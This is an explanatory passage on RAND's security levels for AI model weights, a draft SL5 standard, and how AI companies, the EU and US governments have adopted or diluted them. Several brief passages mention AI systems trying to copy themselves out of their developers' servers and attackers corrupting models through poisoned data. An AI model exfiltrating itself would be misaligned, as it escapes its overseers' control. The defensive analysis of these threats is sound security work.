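By early 2026, confidential computing was closer to everyday use. According to *AI Security Priorities*, which Nevo and Lahav co-wrote, Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it to the servers that handle customers' requests. But a substantial gap remained between demonstrations and working systems. Most projects covered finished models only while they were running, although training involves equally sensitive material. The industry also had no common way to verify that different manufacturers' protected areas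 were secure.

The chips also have security gaps. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. Manufacturers still do not design their chips to resist physical attacks, so they do not meet RAND's condition on that point. Current systems also cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data.

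### Two, four and eight layers

RAND proposes two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even if an attacker completely broke all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any one fails, the whole system fails the test.

If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through two is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. For four layers it is 0.01%, and for eight it is one in 100 million.

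The multiplication is valid only if breaking one layer doesn't make the others easier to break. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the attacker finds a single weakness that opens every layer, such as a corrupt administrator who manages them all. The attacker's overall chance is then about 2% with two layers, 1.01% with four and 1.00% with eight. The last four layers add almost nothing, so the company would do better to remove the shared weakness. Thiergart and colleagues apply this idea to the links between buildings by requiring two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers.

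### Would SL5 be enough?

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about the top two levels. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The optimistic view is hard to reconcile with the severe breaches that US intelligence agencies have suffered despite spending heavily on security. The pessimistic view is harder to test because the most successful operations may never become known. Even if the pessimistic view is right about the strongest attackers, SL4 and SL5 could still keep out weaker ones.

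The most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. At SL4, changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours so that colleagues can object, and staff can't take phones near the machines. At SL5, engineers aren't allowed to break the isolation even to repair a service that is down, and if a key is lost, the data can't be recovered. Experts' estimates of how burdensome such measures would be and how much they would help varied widely.

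RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. The sealed device for running models did not exist, and nobody had settled how such devices would share weights during training or how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the training signals. RAND avoided measures that needed new research, but said that some of the work might take years and that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. In 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed a tamper-proof module for weights as something to develop.

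### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is dated March 2026 and appeared online that May. It draws on nine months of workshops and research with about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data centres, and on advice from senior security leaders. Several people thanked in the draft, including Jason Clinton and Vijay Bolina, had also advised RAND, so it is not an independent check on the 2024 study.

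The requirements build on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and add others for AI. This first version covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as those involving buildings and chips.

In its 2024 benchmark, RAND wanted SL5 to work for models that serve the public. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues instead describes a network with no outside connections, mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research. They argue that the value of that company's model would come increasingly from internal research. The draft therefore doesn't explain how a company could securely sell access to an SL5 model.

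Inside the network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only tested and signed code may run there, and hardware limits how much data can leave. The company can still use its best model to design experiments, but the company runs those experiments outside the enclave. The draft also covers research secrets and sabotage, which RAND left out. One threat it lists is AI systems that might try to copy themselves out, but it has no measures specifically against them yet.

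Thiergart and colleagues set no figure for the output limit and don't know whether suitable chips will be ready in time. Large amounts of data would have to move between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might rule out training one model across several sites. Companies would have to screen all incoming data for attempts to corrupt their models, but nobody can yet reliably detect such attempts by a sophisticated attacker. They also question whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether it means much for a company's own security chief to certify its buildings.

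## How have AI companies and governments received the report?

Many companies and policy writers have adopted RAND's terms for security levels. Far fewer have committed to reaching a particular level, and no frontier company seems to have published enough evidence for outsiders to confirm that it has reached one. A company that writes "security level 3" in a policy might be describing its present defences, promising future ones, or advising the whole industry.

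Companies were also worrying about their weights before the report appeared. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023, eight months before RAND's final text. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, lists model weight security as one of their shared themes. RAND added a scale for comparing one company's defences with another's.

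### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale of security levels most openly. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* came out on 17 May 2024, before RAND's final report, so it drew on the interim paper. The framework had five security levels, numbered 0 to 4, and gave rough RAND equivalents for the top four: L3 for level 1, between L3 and L4 for level 2, L4 for level 3, and L5 for level 4. Google DeepMind had not yet decided which models needed which level.

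It did so in the *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, where it dropped its own scale for RAND's and recommended a level for each "critical capability level", a point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. RAND had left this step to others. The recommendations have changed little since:

| What the model can do | February 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
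| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Help with severe cyberattacks | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Manipulate people on a large scale | Not covered | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Greatly speed up AI research | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

The rating for biological and similar weapons is low even though Nevo considers them the worst misuse of a stolen model. Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with these weapons have few resources and are unlikely to pose a theft threat at the level of RAND's OC3. But the people who use the weights may not be the ones who steal them. A criminal gang could sell a model to a terrorist group that couldn't have stolen it, or an angry employee could post it online.

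Google DeepMind discusses the tradeoff more explicitly for cyberattacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that could help with them, but thinks stronger security is probably not worth the damage to innovation because defenders could use AI too.

A thief with enough computers, however, could use a model that automates AI research to build much more powerful models in a short time. Google DeepMind calls this potentially catastrophic and recommends SL4 despite the cost. But SL4 is meant to stop a state's ordinary operations, and a model like this would surely be worth a top-priority operation. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft SL5 standard for almost exactly this case. Google DeepMind may have stopped at SL4 because nobody knew how to reach SL5, though it doesn't give that as a reason.

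In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. In RAND's scheme, SL3 should stop these attackers. The measures include full-time insider-risk staff, background checks, and a team that hunts for intruders around the clock. Google DeepMind still treats SL3 as stricter, with further measures to prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone. SL2+ therefore improves on SL2, but it is hard to say which class of attacker it should withstand.

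It is also unclear how far these recommendations bind Google. In 2024, the company said that if safeguards were not ready in time, it would pause development or deployment or take additional steps, such as more precise testing. By February 2025, it said its plan "may involve" a pause. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, a model is acceptable if its security reaches the recommended level, or if Google judges the security adequate for another reason, such as matching what other companies give similar models. If every company used that last test, they could all pass with the same low level of security.

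Google DeepMind has adopted the report's vocabulary of security levels and made a heavily qualified commitment. It says that Google tests its infrastructure by trying to break in, and that Google's security may often exceed the recommendations. Its framework doesn't give the test results or the level Google has reached.

Google DeepMind also applies the levels to the risk that a model copies itself out. It acknowledges that RAND did not design them for this, but says it uses RAND's framework because it is "the most useful reference in this area". This is high praise, but it also suggests that there are few alternatives.

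### Anthropic's promise and its revision

Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which cover both model deployment and weight security. The company described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 22 May 2025, it activated ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4. It announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how much data could leave the servers holding them.

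Those controls resemble RAND's proposals, but Anthropic may not have taken them from the report. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief at the time of the study, had advised the authors, so either organization could have influenced the other.

ASL-3 also differs from SL3. Anthropic designed its standard to stop criminals, corporate spies and similar attackers, but not states that specifically target the company. Eight days before activating ASL-3, it changed the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders too. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the company for quietly weakening the requirement just before having to meet it. RAND's SL3 should stop insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

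In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had previously promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It now argued that some of the old commitments made sense only if competitors matched them, because a company that paused alone might fall behind, which would be bad for safety.

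Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes with approval that the recommendations include RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic began recommending this demanding level in the same document in which it stopped promising to pause, and recommending SL4 to everyone is a much weaker commitment than promising to reach it.

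Google DeepMind similarly argues that its recommended security levels will be of limited use to society unless the entire field applies them. This is partly right, because if three companies have equally capable models and only two secure their weights, a thief can steal from the third. The argument is less convincing for a company that is clearly ahead, because a thief can't get an equally capable model elsewhere. Even among equals, good security at two companies leaves fewer places to steal from, and a company can protect its own investment even if its competitors haven't acted.

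Under the new policy, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and is working towards having outside experts review these reports in public. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026, the fourth revision since February, kept this structure.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses its own labels, "High" and "Critical", for dangerous capabilities. It attaches security requirements to them, but because the labels are OpenAI's own, its promises are not directly comparable to Google DeepMind's.

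### Outside estimates of current security

Few outsiders have tried to estimate which security levels companies have reached. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said that this was her own estimate and that companies don't publish the information. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which doesn't meet even SL2, because SL2 confines weights to servers.

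*AI 2027*, a forecast scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, uses RAND's security levels to make a fictional theft plausible. Its fictional leading company is at SL2 in early 2026, and Chinese spies steal the company's best model a year later. The scenario probably introduced the levels to many people who had never opened the report, though it is not evidence about any real company.

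On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not confirm the newspaper's account.

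Anthropic's objection matters because an assessor without inside access can't check much of SL3, such as how many people can copy the weights or how much data a research server sends out. But Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, also told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

The best evidence about Anthropic's security comes from the company itself. Faisal reports that in an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic called its security inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It said that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that chain together new zero-days, and that no frontier developer met the necessary standard. Since SL3 covers insiders, Anthropic is probably somewhat below SL3, regardless of what RAND could see from outside. Anthropic's statement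 is much weaker evidence about OpenAI, because Anthropic has no more access to OpenAI's systems than RAND had to Anthropic's.

Compared with Thiergart's guess of May 2025, the December ratings suggest the leading companies have moved up less than one level in a year and a half, though both figures are too rough to support a precise rate. Companies are at least preparing for spies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and quotes the head of the intelligence company Strider, who says spies target big technology firms "in the same way" as countries.

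### Laws and government plans

Governments have mostly required companies to protect their weights without adopting RAND's scale. The European Union came closest with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. The third draft, from March 2025, called on signatories to meet at least RAND's SL3 goal or an equivalent, and mentioned SL4 and SL5 as higher goals.

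The final text of July 2025 has no such minimum. Under it, each company defines its own security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders as well as outsiders not backed by a state. This list is close to RAND's description of OC3, so the code still follows RAND's method of defining security by type of attacker. The code also exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is consistent with RAND's reasoning.

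METR's example safety frameworks, which developers can use as templates, show the same change. An earlier version called for security that met at least RAND's SL3 goal, while the summary in the August 2025 edition calls only for "robust" measures (METR, 2025). By November, METR was also marking which passages came from SB 53, California's new law on frontier AI (METR, 2025).

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't specify which attackers a company must be able to stop. The published descriptions are useful for comparing companies only if they are specific enough, and security teams have good reasons to keep the details vague.

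The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for data centres that run AI on the government's most sensitive data to be able to resist attacks by the most capable states. This resembles RAND's SL5, but the plan covers the government's own use of AI and doesn't require private developers to meet RAND's levels.

In June 2025, members of both parties in the House of Representatives introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. It would have the National Security Agency write an AI security "playbook" on how to protect advanced models from theft, including which levels of security would need substantial government involvement. RAND had argued that SL5 would probably need such help. The similarity suggests that RAND may have influenced the bill, but it isn't enough to show that it did.

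Most efforts to manage the risks are still voluntary rather than required by law, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

### How a measuring scale became a set of targets

Google DeepMind quotes RAND's warning that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime, and says it has adopted the goals behind the levels rather than the lists of measures. It also recommends a minimum level for the whole field. Thiergart's SL5 Task Force made the highest level its goal. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, December 2026) describes SL3 as the "required" standard, although no law requires it.

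"Securing AI Model Weights" ties each numbered level to a class of attacker, so anyone who believes that a state might steal a model will naturally read SL4 or SL5 as the level to aim for.

Such a target is hard to check. A regulator who enforced RAND's lists of measures would encourage box-ticking. If the rules set only goals, as in Google DeepMind's approach, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has met them. A sensible compromise would be to let companies choose their own measures but have independent teams attack the resulting system, with time, money and access matched to the class in question.

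The level numbers are easy to confuse. Google DeepMind's "level 2" of 2024 corresponded to RAND's L3 or L4, while its "security level 2" of 2025 corresponds to RAND's SL2, so someone comparing the two documents could mistakenly think the company had kept the same standard. The 2024 table also mentions "SLSA Build L3", which is from a separate scale for software supply chain security. Counting Anthropic's ASL-3, a "3" means something different on at least four scales.

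### Objections and replies

There is little published criticism of the RAND report itself. Most objections come from people who accept its framework but doubt that companies can or should reach its higher security levels.

One of their main concerns is that strict security would hold back AI development. Google DeepMind recommends less than SL3 for cyber and manipulation risks, citing the harm to innovation. Thiergart, who wants companies to be able to reach SL5, concedes that the strict separation of information in most US government programmes would slow AI companies down too much. She also thinks few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She proposes adapting government methods to the industry and inventing new ones where they don't fit.

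According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had also advised RAND, told the *Financial Times* that the companies' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risks, and that governments should require them to do more. She has a point, since a company that warns of catastrophe if someone steals its model can't easily argue that protecting it is too expensive. But her comment doesn't settle whether security at SL4 or SL5 is worth its cost, and nobody has published a serious estimate of the cost or the benefit at those levels.

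Thiergart thinks that companies can reach SL4 on their own but need the government's help to reach SL5, the top level, partly to vet staff. She says that the usual US security clearance is too slow for AI companies and that many of their technical staff aren't US citizens. She suggested that officials offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach SL4 or SL5, and that intelligence agencies test the companies' defences. These rewards would require someone to certify the levels, which would turn RAND's scale into a compliance regime, though it wasn't meant to be one.

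Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government should treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies as a business decision. This follows from RAND's point that most of the harm from a theft would fall on the public. The change would also give the government much more influence over private companies, which people who distrust governments with powerful AI may see as a danger.

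Google DeepMind partly accepts the objection that freely downloadable models make strict security less useful. It says it may lower its recommended security level if similar models are available with weaker protection, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Thiergart replies that security would still matter if China caught up and continued to publish its models, because competing countries would then have more reason to sabotage each other's systems. She argues that if AI begins to speed up its own development, even a short interruption could make a country lose its lead permanently. That may be a good reason to secure data centres, but it concerns sabotage rather than the theft of weights. RAND's study did not cover sabotage, so a company that reached SL5 for weights would still have to assess separately how well it had protected its models from tampering.
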